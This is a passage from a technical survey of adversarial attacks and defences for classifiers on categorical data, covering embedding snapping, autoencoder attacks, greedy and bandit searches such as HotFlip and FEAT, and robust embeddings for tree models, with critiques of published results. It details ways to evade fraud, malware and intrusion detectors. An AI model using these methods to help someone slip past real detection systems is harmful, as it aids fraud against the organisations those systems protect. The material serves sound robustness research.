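A later defence works without generating attacks. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty during training that makes the classifier less sensitive to individual categorical features. Across datasets from several fields, it reports average accuracy under attack 0.4% to 12.2% higher than with the best existing robust training methods, especially on datasets with many dimensions.

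## Attacking through learned embeddings

Many neural networks first convert each category to a learned vector. The vector's entries are real numbers, so a white-box attacker can move it along the gradient, as with a pixel, and then choose a category. Some attacks use the target network's own embedding table. Others, which fail in different ways, train a second network that turns the whole record into a single vector.

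### Moving a category's vector and snapping it back

Suppose a small network places Android at position 0 and desktop at position 1, computes the score 0.3 − position, and flags positive scores. It flags Android and accepts any position above 0.3. An attacker who starts from Android follows the gradient to 0.4, where the score is −0.1, but no device has that position. Android is 0.4 away and desktop is 0.6 away, so snapping to the nearest category returns the input to Android and undoes the attack.

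A valid attack still exists, because desktop scores −0.7. The attacker missed it by stopping too early. Any point between 0.3 and 0.5 evades the network but snaps back to Android, so an attack that searches for the smallest successful movement will usually end in that range. An attack that snaps after every step and continues until an actual category evades the network would find desktop.

Moving a vector further in embedding space doesn't always help the attacker. The fraud detector's embedding table assigns 1.0 to Android, 0.3 to "other", −0.4 to the iPhone and −0.5 to desktop. With a free address and two purchases, the score is 0.7 plus the device's value. A vector at −0.8 scores −0.1 and appears to evade detection, but the nearest device is desktop, which still scores 0.2. Cat-PGD avoids this error because its blends stay within the range the categories cover, which a free vector can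 leave.

Researchers who work on text met this problem earlier. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, built on a training method that moved word vectors in any direction. The results were hard to turn back into words, and the method's inventors presented it only as a way to stabilise training. Sato and colleagues allowed only combinations of the directions that lead to existing words, in practice the ten nearest. However, *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) points out that nothing constrained the weights in these combinations, so a vector could still move away from its neighbours. Its own method keeps only the neighbour direction that best matches the gradient step. Even then, the vector can move the wrong distance. In the fraud detector, the path from Android to desktop continues straight on to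 −0.8.

### Choosing the category

Which category is nearest depends on the distance measure. Suppose the attack ends at (2, 1), the vector for "other" is (2, 0) and the vector for "desktop" is (4, 2). By straight-line distance, "other" is nearest, at 1 compared with 2.24 for "desktop". Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so "desktop" is nearest, with a score of 1 compared with 0.89 for "other". *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023), which attacked a detector of machine-written news, used cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.18, chosen so that only one or two words changed per article. If each category's vector were a single number, cosine similarity would distinguish only positive values from negative ones.

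Rare categories are a problem under either measure. Training updates a category's vector only when that category appears in a record, so a rare category's vector may stay close to its random starting point. Its distance from other vectors is then a poor guide to how the category affects the network's output.

Neither measure includes the attacker's costs, but a simple way to account for them is to restrict the candidates before snapping. *SemAttack* (2022), an attack on text classifiers, moves a word's vector and after each step picks the closest word from an allowed set. For a table, the allowed set could contain the categories that the attacker can still afford. With a $5 budget, someone attacking the fraud detector could snap to a paid address but not to a work address, which costs $8.

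A better remedy is to choose the category by its effect on the loss. In the two-device example, scoring both devices shows that desktop is the answer. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) combines this with movement through the embedding space. Its attack takes several words near the current one, puts each into the text and scores the result, so the model scores only actual texts. If one of the words changes the prediction, the attack stops. Otherwise, it adds up the directions towards these words, weighting each by how much the loss rose per unit of distance, then moves the current word's vector in the combined direction and snaps to the nearest word.

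When a feature has four values, scoring all four is simpler than using embeddings. Embeddings become useful when a feature has hundreds of values and the attacker needs a shortlist. The attacker can also get a shortlist by using the gradient to rank the categories. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) keeps the embedding vectors fixed and treats the attack as choosing which vector the model receives.

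### Snapping merchant codes in bank records

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, applied snapping to networks that take a client's sequence of bank transactions as input. The networks predict the client's age group, whether the client will leave the bank, or whether they will default on a loan. Each transaction has an amount, a time and a merchant code for the type of transaction, such as drugstore or cash machine. Each of the four datasets has between 187 and 409 codes.

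The attack picks a transaction at random, moves the embedding of its merchant code by one gradient sign step, and replaces the code with the one whose embedding is closest to the result. To change several transactions, it repeats these steps for one transaction at a time. Clients can't rewrite their past purchases, so a second version adds new transactions to the end of the sequence and attacks only those. A third version accepts the closest code only if it is plausible in context according to a language model trained on transactions. The attacker works on a substitute network trained on 35% of the data, while the target network is trained on the other 65%.

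Fursov and colleagues report fooling the target with a probability of at least 0.8 after changing no more than two transactions on average. But their formula counts any change in the prediction, including a change from a wrong answer to the right one. On three of the four datasets, the target networks were only 55% to 67% accurate, so many of the original predictions were wrong.

Another attack in the same study doesn't use gradients. It builds 100 candidate sequences from merchant codes drawn from a language model, then keeps the one that best fools the substitute model. Adversarial training and a separate attack detector stopped most of the other attacks but not this one. This suggests that a defence tested only against gradient steps and snapping may look stronger than it is.

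### Encoding the whole record

An embedding table treats each feature separately, so it can't prevent combinations such as a year of death that precedes the year of birth. Levy, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, tried to capture such relations with a network that reads the whole record. They call a changed record x* valid if it meets two conditions:

- P(X = x* | y) > ε, so the record is not too improbable among records with the same true label y,
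- x*ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i that the attacker can't change, such as a patient's blood type.

They call the first condition consistency and the second feasibility. Consistency rules out impossible single values, such as a fractional number of children, and impossible combinations. But it also excludes records that are merely unusual. If no past fraudster had used a desktop with a work address, that combination would be invalid under the definition, even though the fraud detector's attacker could buy it for $10. In a table with many features, every exact record is also very improbable, which makes ε hard to choose.

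Levy and colleagues first train an embedding network with a triplet loss, which pulls a record toward another of the same class and pushes it away from one of a different class. They then freeze this network and add a single output layer that predicts the label. The combined network is a surrogate for the target model, which may be a decision tree or another model without useful gradients.

The attack on the surrogate repeats four steps:

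1. Find the changeable feature with the largest gradient, ignoring features already selected.
2. Compute a step for all selected features that raises the loss while keeping the record's embedding close to the original one.
3. Add the step to those features.
4. Move each feature to a value it can take, such as a whole number or an existing category.

The method stops when the surrogate misclassifies the record or no changeable features remain. It has no decoder, and although the embedding shapes the gradients, the steps change the record's own features, where categories are coded as consecutive integers. Levy and colleagues call the gradient for an unordered feature "arbitrary at best" and hope that the embedding makes it more informative. A small step from code 0 can still lead only to code 1, whichever category that code represents.

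The tests used 500 records each from datasets of loan applications, intensive care records and Airbnb listings. The table gives the average number of features changed in successful attacks on the surrogate. The last two columns show how often the resulting records also fooled a gradient-boosted model, first with features chosen by the surrogate's gradients and then with features chosen by their importance to the target.

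| Dataset | Features (unchangeable) | Features changed | Success on surrogate | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, features chosen by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 52 (22) | 2.27 | 98.2% | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Intensive care | 126 (81) | 3.51 | 94.4% | 27.0% | 36.3% |
| Airbnb | 157 (48) | 5.28 | 99.8% | 14.4% | 29.8% |

The success rates on the surrogate are high partly because it is easy to attack. For loans, it reduces 52 features to four numbers and applies one layer to them. Most attacks on boosted trees failed, and these results matter more because banks and hospitals are more likely to use such models. Choosing features by importance helped in every case, but it requires knowledge of the target model that a black-box attacker may not have.

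Changes to categorical features made up most of the total on the loan and Airbnb datasets. Most categorical features in the Airbnb data record whether a property has a particular amenity. The order of the codes doesn't matter when a feature has only two values, so the method's success on Airbnb doesn't show that it works on a feature with more values, such as device type.

The experiments also don't test consistency, the method's main purpose. Step 4 makes each feature valid on its own, so a record with the years of birth and death in the wrong order would pass. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this step doesn't ensure a plausible combination, and leave measuring plausibility to future work. Kireev and colleagues, in their paper on cost and utility, object that the method can't guarantee a feasible record, meaning one the attacker could actually produce. They incorrectly describe the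 method as searching in the embedding space and mapping the result back, but their objection also holds for the published algorithm. Their own graph search avoids the problem because it visits only feasible records.

### Searching inside an autoencoder

The 2025 on-manifold attack by He and colleagues uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks (an encoder and a decoder) trained to compress records and reconstruct them. The encoder turns a record into a mean and a variance for each of the 8 or 16 numbers in a latent vector. The decoder turns a latent vector back into a record, with one number for each numeric feature and a set of probabilities for each categorical feature. Taking the most probable category (argmax) gives a valid value.

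Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so that nearby vectors decode to similar, realistic records. An additional loss term trains a small classifier on the latent vectors so that they retain information about the label. He et al. also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce records that a second network classifies as real. On the Adult data, the GAN reconstructed only 11.6% of categories correctly, compared with 98.6% for the autoencoder.

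To attack a record, the method encodes it as z and looks for a shift δ that minimises

λ × max(f_y − max_{i≠y} f_i + κ, 0) + ‖δ‖².

Here f_i is the target model's output for class i on the record decoded from z + δ, and y is the correct class. The first term reaches zero when a wrong class leads by the margin κ, which is 0 in the experiments. The second term keeps the shift δ small.

He and colleagues fixed the weight λ at 1, which can make the attack fail even when a successful shift exists. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the smallest shift that overturns it has a squared length of 3. The formula gives 2 for no shift and 3 for the successful one, so the attack, which minimizes this value, fails. In a test on the Adult data, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and the average length of the shift from 0.45 to 0.85. They tried no values above 1, so their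 success rates may understate how vulnerable the models are.

They compared the attack with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, both applied to the inputs, and with two autoencoder attacks adapted from image research. None of these was designed for categorical data. The targets were a multilayer perceptron, a soft decision tree and a transformer for tables. The table gives percentages for the multilayer perceptron on the five datasets with categorical features. The "in-distribution" columns give the success rate multiplied by the share of attacked records that pass an outlier test.

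| Dataset | Categories reconstructed | PGD, success | PGD, in-distribution | Autoencoder attack, success | Autoencoder attack, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 98.6 | 95.8 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 42.6 |
| Phishing | 95.5 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 80.6 |
| German credit | 73.9 | 89.5 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Electricity | 99.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 77.8 |
| Forest cover | 100.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 56.7 |

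PGD's successful records often fail the outlier test, while most of the autoencoder attack's pass it. The exception is German credit, which has only 1,000 records. The autoencoder learned that dataset poorly, and PGD did far better even by the in-distribution measure. On Adult, DeltaZ, one of the adapted attacks, also beat the autoencoder attack, with an in-distribution rate of 50.0%.

The outlier test measures distance in the latent space of the same autoencoder that the attack uses, and the attack explicitly keeps its movement there small, so a different test of realism might give the method less of an advantage. The test's printed formula also compares a distance with a threshold meant for squared distances. With 16 latent dimensions, the threshold is 26.3 when it should be √26.3 ≈ 5.1, so if the code follows the formula, the outlier rates are too low.

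Multiplying the two rates also assumes that successful attacks are no more likely to be outliers than failed ones. On Adult, 51.0% of autoencoder attacks succeeded and 16.5% of the attacked records were outliers, so the share that both succeeded and passed the outlier test could be anywhere from 34.5% to 51.0%. For PGD, the range is 17.6% to 21.8%, so the autoencoder attack still outperforms PGD on this dataset under the test as used.

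### What a decoder guarantees

Argmax guarantees that every categorical feature has exactly one category, which rules out the two-device transaction, but it doesn't guarantee that the decoded record still evades the model. Suppose a decoder for the fraud detector gives device probabilities of (0.40, 0.25, 0.35, 0) and email probabilities of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), with two purchases. The detector scores these fractions at about −0.20. After argmax, the transaction comes from an Android phone with a paid address and scores 0.6. Argmax has no useful gradient, so an attack has to search with the probabilities or some other substitute, then check whether the final record evades the model. With κ = 0, the search objective also doesn't reward going beyond the decision boundary, so a small change in score during decoding can undo the evasion.

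The decoded record may also be far from the original. A short step in the latent space can change several features at once, and its length has no fixed relation to dollars or to the number of changes. Encoding and decoding can change a record even without an attack. In the German credit data, the autoencoder gets 26% of categories wrong, so it changes about 2.9 of a record's 11 categorical features on average. On Adult, which has eight categorical features, it changes about 0.1.

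Numeric features add to this, because a decoder rarely reproduces the original number exactly. On Adult, which has 12 features, four of them numeric, the attack changed an average of 4.66 features. If the count includes every small difference, reconstruction alone accounts for about 4.1 of those changes and the attack for little more than 0.5.

This may explain why attempts to reduce the number of changes failed. With a smooth penalty on the number of changed features, the attack still changed between 4.65 and 4.88 features on average. An L1 penalty at its strongest setting lowered the average only to 4.55, while the success rate fell from 51% to 29%. He and colleagues also tried undoing changes one by one after the attack, but this helped for only one combination of dataset and model. They conclude that most of the changes are necessary for the attack to work. The undoing experiment supports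 that view, since reversing a slight shift in a number should seldom stop an attack from working.

A decoder also doesn't protect features that the attacker can't change. The on-manifold attack has no constraint for them, so on Adult it can change a person's race or sex. A tester can copy the original values back into the decoded record, but this may undo the evasion or create a combination of values that doesn't occur. Kireev and colleagues' objection applies here too, because an autoencoder learns which records are common, and the training data contain no information about what an attacker can alter or afford.

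The re-encoding check described earlier still works, but the tester should first decode the original record with no shift and score the result. If the prediction already differs from the one for the original record, the autoencoder's reconstruction error caused the change, and it should not count as a successful search.

### Robust embeddings for decision trees

Embeddings can also help the defender. Adversarial training with gradients works for neural networks but not for decision trees, which banks often prefer. In their work on universal robust embeddings, Kireev and colleagues train a neural network and use only its embedding table to prepare the inputs of a tree model. They take the table from the first layer because later layers discard information. Without robust training, LightGBM's accuracy on card transactions was 81.2% with ordinary inputs, 81.0% with first-layer embeddings and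 78.9% with last-layer embeddings.

Ordinary adversarial training isn't well suited to this, because the network can become robust through its later layers, which the tree never receives. Kireev and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of training:

1. Hold the embeddings fixed and train the rest of the network on unchanged records.
2. Hold the rest of the network fixed and train the embeddings on records attacked with Cat-PGD.

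Only the embeddings are trained against attacks, so the robustness has to come from them. Suppose the fraud detector's attacker has $5, which is enough for any device or a paid address but not for a work address. Training would tend to push the four devices' vectors together, and likewise the vectors for free and paid addresses, because an attacker could exploit any difference within either group. The work address's vector can stay apart, so a work address can still count as evidence of an honest customer. This depends on the prices being right. If work addresses became available for $4, the attacker could buy one and exploit the difference that training had preserved.

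Moving the vectors closer together isn't enough to protect a tree. If the devices end up at 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.13, a neural network will hardly distinguish them, but a tree can split at 0.105 and treat Android differently from the rest. The method therefore groups vectors within a threshold distance of each other and replaces each vector with its group's average, here 0.115. Changing the device then leaves the tree's input unchanged. For merged categories, this protects against every attack, including untested ones. But merging blocks changes between categories in both directions, even when an attacker can feasibly make the change in only one.

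The last step is to train the tree model on the merged embeddings with a standard library. The table shows percentage accuracy on balanced datasets before and after a graph search attack on actual records.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Ordinary inputs, unchanged records | Ordinary inputs, under attack | Robust embeddings, unchanged records | Robust embeddings, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
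| IEEECIS, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2 | 53.9 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| | Random forest | 83.6 | 48.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| BAF, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1 | 49.2 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| | Random forest | 72.3 | 42.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Credit, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1 | 69.9 | 79.6 | 72.5 |
| | Random forest | 78.0 | 55.2 | 73.4 | 66.7 |

With robust embeddings, LightGBM's accuracy on IEEECIS rises 24.6 points under attack and falls 1.9 points on unchanged records, so its average accuracy improves once attackers are active in more than about 7% of cases. This threshold is 25% on BAF and 57% on Credit, where the gain under attack is only 2.6 points.

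On IEEECIS and BAF, the random forest has the same accuracy with and without an attack. This would happen if merging had removed every difference the attacker could exploit. A forest trained without the features the attacker can change would be just as immune, but the results table doesn't include one, so it is hard to tell how much useful information the embeddings preserve.

An experiment on BAF separates the effects of training and merging. The model is a boosted ensemble of stumps (single-split trees). Each cell gives accuracy on unchanged records, then accuracy under attack. A higher threshold merges more categories.

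| Merging threshold | Alternating training | Ordinary adversarial training | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no merging) | 74.9 / 48.3 | 74.3 / 48.3 | 74.5 / 49.1 |
| 0.05 | 74.1 / 51.9 | 72.4 / 51.0 | 71.7 / 44.7 |
| 0.10 | 71.9 / 61.4 | 71.8 / 55.1 | 71.7 / 44.7 |
| 0.15 | 71.6 / 70.9 | 70.8 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 44.7 |
| 0.20 | 68.1 / 67.7 | 70.8 / 53.4 | 68.8 / 47.3 |

The large gain appears only when alternating training is combined with merging. Without merging, the robust embeddings do no better under attack than random ones, and merging random embeddings doesn't help because it groups unrelated categories. The threshold also affects accuracy. The paper's main results for stumps on BAF match the last row, although a threshold of 0.15 gives higher accuracy with and without an attack.

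The quality of the network that supplies the embeddings also matters. The main results use TabNet. With embeddings from FT-Transformer, a more recent network for tabular data, LightGBM reached 71.4% on BAF both with and without an attack, about three to four points higher than with TabNet embeddings.

Training stumps with robust embeddings is much faster than an older method that makes boosted stumps robust to changes of limited L1 length. On IEEECIS, the older method took 233 minutes, while training the embeddings took 9.5 minutes and training the stumps on them took a few seconds. The older method's stumps were also 11.1% accurate under attack, compared with 66.3% for stumps with robust embeddings. This isn't a fair test of the older method, because the attacker's dollar costs don't correspond to the L1 lengths it was built to resist.

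Robust embeddings also give some protection when transferred to a neural network trained without attacks. On IEEECIS, they raised TabNet's accuracy under attack from 40.1% to 61.9%, but lowered its accuracy on unchanged records from 79.0% to 69.0%. Training TabNet directly with Cat-PGD gave higher accuracy both under attack and on unchanged records. On Credit, TabNet with transferred embeddings had 71.5% accuracy under attack, about one point lower than with Cat-PGD training, and 82.1% on unchanged records, about nine points higher.

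## Changing one feature value at a time by greedy search

An attacker can avoid fractions, blends and snapping by scoring only actual records. Greedy search does this one change at a time:

1. Score every record that differs from the current one by a single allowed change.
2. Keep the record with the highest loss, which in the fraud detector is the one with the lowest score.
3. Repeat with the features not yet changed, until the classifier gives the wrong answer or the budget runs out.

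In this section, the budget is the number of features the attacker can change. The next section adds prices. If the fraud detector's attacker can add one purchase at a time, the search works as follows.

| Change | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2, with a desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 0.20 | (already made) |
| iPhone | 0.30 | – |
| Work address | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Paid address | 0.60 | −0.90 |
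| Other device | 1.00 | – |
| One extra purchase | 1.55 | 0.05 |

After nine queries, the attacker has a record with a desktop and a work address. It costs $10, although a $6 record would also evade the detector. When a score only adds up the features' contributions, as this one does, greedy search finds the best record for any given number of changed features.

With n features of d values each, the first round takes n(d − 1) queries, and k rounds take

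(d − 1) × (n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1)).

For 20 features with ten values each, greedy search takes 810 queries to make five changes, whereas trying every combination of five changes would take about 915 million. The search needs scores but no gradients, so it works on decision trees and on black-box models that return scores. A tester can rule out an impossible change by leaving it out of step 1.

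Yang and colleagues used greedy search to reduce the accuracy of character-based text networks to the level of random guessing by changing five characters. But the number of queries grows with the number of values per feature. If the 20 features have 1,103 values each, as in the intrusion data from the section on probabilities, five rounds take about 99,000 queries per record.

### Estimating every change from one gradient

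Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced most of these queries with an estimate. If a feature currently has category a, switching it to b changes the one-hot input by e_b − e_a, where e_a and e_b are the one-hot vectors of the two categories. The estimated change in the loss is the gradient dotted with that difference:

∇ℓ · (e_b − e_a) = ∂ℓ/∂x_b − ∂ℓ/∂x_a.

One forward pass through the network and one backward pass give all the derivatives, so the attacker can rank every single change by subtraction.

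In the fraud detector, the score's derivatives for the device columns are the four device contributions. Switching from Android to desktop changes the score by −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5, which is exact because the score is linear. The estimate for the logistic loss is less accurate: the estimated rise is 0.23, but the actual rise is 0.43. The changes are still ranked correctly because the loss depends on the record only through the score. Subtracting the derivatives also gives the same result for the two detectors that agree on all real records, because a constant added to every device column cancels out.

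Ebrahimi and colleagues make several changes by recomputing the gradient after each one and using a beam search, which keeps the b most promising records at every step instead of one. Each step takes b forward and b backward passes. Scoring every possible change exactly would multiply the forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

An attack on a character-based news classifier used a beam of ten and changed up to 10% of the characters. The classifier then gave a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. Greedy search did worse, especially at producing confident errors. Restricting the allowed changes had a larger effect than the choice of search method. On a word-based classifier of film reviews, the attack could replace a word only with another of the same type and a similar embedding. It succeeded with one or two changes on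 just 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had got right.

The estimate is also fast enough for adversarial training. Training on flipped characters cut the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% and slightly lowered the error rate on unchanged articles. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose all the flips for training from a single gradient, but they used beam search in the test. They attribute much of the remaining vulnerability to this difference.

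### When the estimate misleads

The gradient describes the effect of a very small step away from the current category, but the attacker has to switch to another category entirely. The earlier detector, with the score |v₁ − v₂| − 0.5, gives both of its categories a score of 0.5 and flags them both. At (1, 0) its derivatives are 1 and −1, so the attacker estimates that switching category will change the score by −2, from 0.5 to −1.5, when the score actually stays at 0.5.

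The gradient can also miss a change that works. Suppose a network's score is 0.7 − 2 × max(0, v − 0.5), where v is the desktop column. At v = 0 the derivative is zero, so switching to desktop appears to have no effect, but setting v to 1 lowers the score from 0.7 to −0.3. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are common in neural networks, have the same flat region.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that first-order estimates fail both because such networks have kinks and because replacement words are far apart. Their attack uses the gradient only to choose which words to change. It picks the five whose embeddings have the longest gradient vectors, then scores every combination of their allowed replacements. The table gives success rates against a convolutional network, with up to 20%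 of the words changed.

| Attack | Fake news | Spam | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate only | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy search with exact scores | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient picks words, exact scores pick replacements | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The first two rows show how much the attacker loses by relying on the estimate. The third row's lead over the second is harder to interpret, because the network randomly switched off 5% of its units even during the test. As Lei and colleagues point out, this noise can hide the effect of a single replacement, so it handicaps a search that changes one word at a time.

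Scoring all combinations is feasible only when features have few values. Two features with 1,103 values each give over a million records. For such features, a tester can use the estimate to shortlist perhaps 50 changes per round and score those exactly.

### Keeping or undoing earlier changes

Plain greedy search never reconsiders a change. Forward stepwise greedy search does so to a limited extent. After t changes, the attacker can keep or undo each of them, which gives 2^t subsets. The search combines every new change with every subset and keeps the best result. With N features and M values per feature, the round after t changes therefore takes

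(N − t) × M × 2^t

queries. This can free part of the budget when a later change makes an earlier one unnecessary. It doesn't try new values for features that have already changed, so a desktop can go back to Android but can't become "other".

The doubling soon accounts for most of the queries. On the intrusion data, five rounds take about 576,000 queries, nearly six times as many as plain greedy search. *AdvCat* (2022), a framework for assessing the robustness of classifiers in cybersecurity, uses stepwise greedy search because it needs no access to the model's parameters. It adds two alternatives that need less computation, because the computation for stepwise greedy search rises steeply with the number of features.

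OMPGS, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2020, reduces the number of queries in each round to L × 2^t by searching only the L features with the longest gradient vectors. It is named after orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method that builds an approximation by repeatedly adding the component that looks most useful.

Ranking features by gradient length has a flaw that HotFlip's subtraction avoids: the ranking can change when the detector is rewritten. In the fraud detector, the gradient of the score has length √1.5 ≈ 1.22 for the device columns and √1.09 ≈ 1.04 for the email columns, so the device ranks first. Rewriting the detector as before, this time adding 1 to the email contributions, raises the email gradient's length to 1.97, and email ranks first. The largest possible reduction in score is 1.5 for the device and 1.4 for the email in both versions. Ranking features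 by their largest difference between categories is therefore safer.

### FEAT: treating features as slot machines

*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* introduced FEAT, which avoids the doubling by borrowing from the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to good ones. In FEAT, each feature is a machine, and playing it means changing that feature. The reward is

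G = (highest output for a wrong class) − (output for the correct class) + 1,

which exceeds 1 when the classifier gives a wrong answer.

The attack works as follows:

1. Rank the features by the length of their gradients and keep the top L.
2. Try a change to each of these L features and record the reward.
3. For τ rounds, change the feature with the highest confidence bound and record the new reward.
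4. Compute new gradients from the changed record and start again, until the attack succeeds or the budget or time limit runs out.

The confidence bound for feature l after t rounds is

B_l = r_l + √(α × v_l × log t / t_l) + (log t) / t_l,

where r_l is the feature's average reward so far, v_l is the variance of its rewards and t_l is the number of times the attack has tried it. The last two terms are large for features with few tries, and a larger α puts more weight on features with unpredictable rewards.

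The last term probably determines most choices. In the FEAT paper's appendix, τ = 5 and τ = 6 worked best. In round 5, this term gives a feature tried once a bonus of log 5 = 1.61, and a feature tried twice 0.80. Before the attack succeeds, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a feature's reward is rarely far enough ahead to make up that difference of about 0.8. FEAT therefore usually moves on to a new feature, and behaves much like a search that scores the shortlisted features once and changes them in order. This saves queries because the features aren't all scored again after every change.

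Bandit theory normally assumes that each machine's average payout stays fixed, but changing one feature can alter the effect of changing another, so FEAT restarts the bandit every τ rounds. In tests, the rewards of the ten most sensitive features hardly varied over six rounds, but there is no proof that this holds in general.

The paper also proves a bound on FEAT's regret, the total reward lost by not always playing the best machine. The bound contains the factor α / (α − 2), so it applies only when α is above 2. More importantly, low regret is a poor guide to an attack's success, because a gambler minimizes regret by returning to the best machine every time, while an attacker who keeps changing the device never changes the email address. The bound doesn't compare FEAT's result with the best combination of changes.

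Anyone who reimplements the algorithm should check the budget after every change. The printed version checks it only before each block of τ rounds, so an attack that has already changed four features under a budget of five could go on to change nine.

### FEAT's results on four datasets

The researchers compared FEAT with stepwise greedy search, OMPGS, Lei and colleagues' attack, and a version of FEAT that shortlists features at random instead of by gradient. Each cell gives the success rate and average number of queries.

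| Attack | Intrusion, 5 changes | Malware, 14 changes | Health records, 6 changes | Reviews, 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise greedy | 80% / 37,000 | 88% / 213,256 | 84% / 58,000 | 97% / 24,000 |
| OMPGS | 77% / 127 | 80% / 27,758 | 94% / 35 | 96% / 7,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 59% / 2,100 | 67% / 18,563 | 94% / 204 | 78% / 10,000 |
| FEAT, random shortlist | 74% / 2,500 | 87% / 9,959 | 94% / 7,108 | 90% / 2,057 |
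| FEAT | 92% / 111 | 91% / 5,923 | 94% / 20 | 97% / 887 |

FEAT matches or beats every other method's success rate on all four datasets and always uses the fewest queries. On the intrusion data, it takes 0.28 seconds per record, compared with 136 seconds for stepwise greedy search.

Most of the reduction in queries on the intrusion data comes from using gradients, since OMPGS needs only 127 queries there. Gradient computations don't count as queries, so the table understates how much computation both methods need. FEAT's 111 queries are hard to reconcile with the paper's formula for the number of queries, (L × M + τ) × T for T iterations. With 1,103 values per feature, even a shortlist of one feature would need more than 1,103 queries. The code may use gradients to choose the new values as well as the features.

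Stepwise greedy search's 80% may reflect the time limit more than the method. Each attack had 1,000 seconds. At this test's average of about 270 queries per second, the search would run out of time during its fourth round, before it could use all five changes. A plain greedy attack in the PCAA experiments reached 91.1% with five changes on the same intrusion data, although against a different classifier.

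The comparison with Lei and colleagues' attack has a similar problem. Scoring all combinations for two features of the intrusion data would take about 1.2 million queries, but the test used an average of 2,100. It must have varied one feature at a time or used short lists of values, and either would remove much of the attack's advantage.

Small differences in the table mean little. On the reviews, stepwise greedy search's success rate fell from 97% to 95% when the budget rose from six changes to eight, although a larger budget can't make this search less successful on the same records. The choice of α matters more. On the health records, FEAT's reported figures are for α = 8, while α = 2 and α = 4 each gave about 90%, four points below OMPGS. If the researchers chose α using the test records, the reported figures slightly overstate FEAT's performance.

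The gradient ranking helps most when a few features dominate. In the intrusion data, changing one particular position out of 20 shifts the classifier's output by more than 0.5 on average, while changing any other shifts it by less than 0.2. FEAT's performance drops by 18 points there when a random shortlist replaces the gradient ranking, but by only four points on the malware data, where all the features have similar effects.

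Only the malware data resembles an ordinary table. It describes about 31,000 Windows programs by 5,000 yes-or-no signatures, each with a fixed meaning. The intrusion data has 20 columns, but they are positions in a sequence of incident logs. The health records are sequences of up to 200 medical visits with diagnosis codes, and the reviews are text. None of the four datasets mixes feature types, such as a device type, an amount and a count, and all the target models are neural networks. FEAT's results therefore support using it on long records with many flags or codes, but are little evidence of how it would perform on a table with a dozen mixed features, where plain greedy search already takes little computation.

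### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Lei and colleagues treat the attack as choosing which features to change. Let f(S) be the highest output for the wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only features in the set S. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers. But f never falls as S grows, because the attacker can leave the added features unchanged. Greedy search therefore has a guarantee if f is also submodular, meaning that adding a feature to a small set raises f by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one.

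To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the best set has k features. Adding all k of them to the attacker's current set would close the remaining gap to the optimum. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so the best single feature closes at least 1/k of it. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is less than 1/e ≈ 0.37. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the largest possible increase.

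Even with this guarantee, greedy search may not fool the classifier. For example, if the output for "honest" starts at 0.10 and the best five changes would raise it to 0.70, greedy search is guaranteed to raise it by only 0.38, to 0.48. At 0.48, the detector still flags the transaction.

Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two kinds of network. The first is a convolutional text network that takes the largest response of each filter over the whole text. Once one word produces a strong response, further words can add little, so returns diminish. The proof assumes that

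- the windows of words don't overlap,
- the output weights are non-negative,
- no replacement lowers the response of any filter,
- the network has no dropout or softmax layer.

The second is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, with positive weights and a concave activation function, meaning one whose slope never increases. Concavity rules out ReLUs, whose slope rises from 0 to 1. Neither theorem covers the networks in the experiments, because the convolutional network used dropout and the recurrent one had 512 hidden units.

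The first theorem also fails as stated when a feature has more than one possible replacement. Suppose a network adds up the largest responses of three filters, A, B and C, all of which start at 0. Feature 1 can take a value that raises A and B to 1, or another that raises C to 1. Feature 2 can raise B to 1, and feature 3 can raise A to 1. This satisfies every assumption, and the best outputs are:

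| Features the attacker may change | Best output | Best output with feature 3 added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

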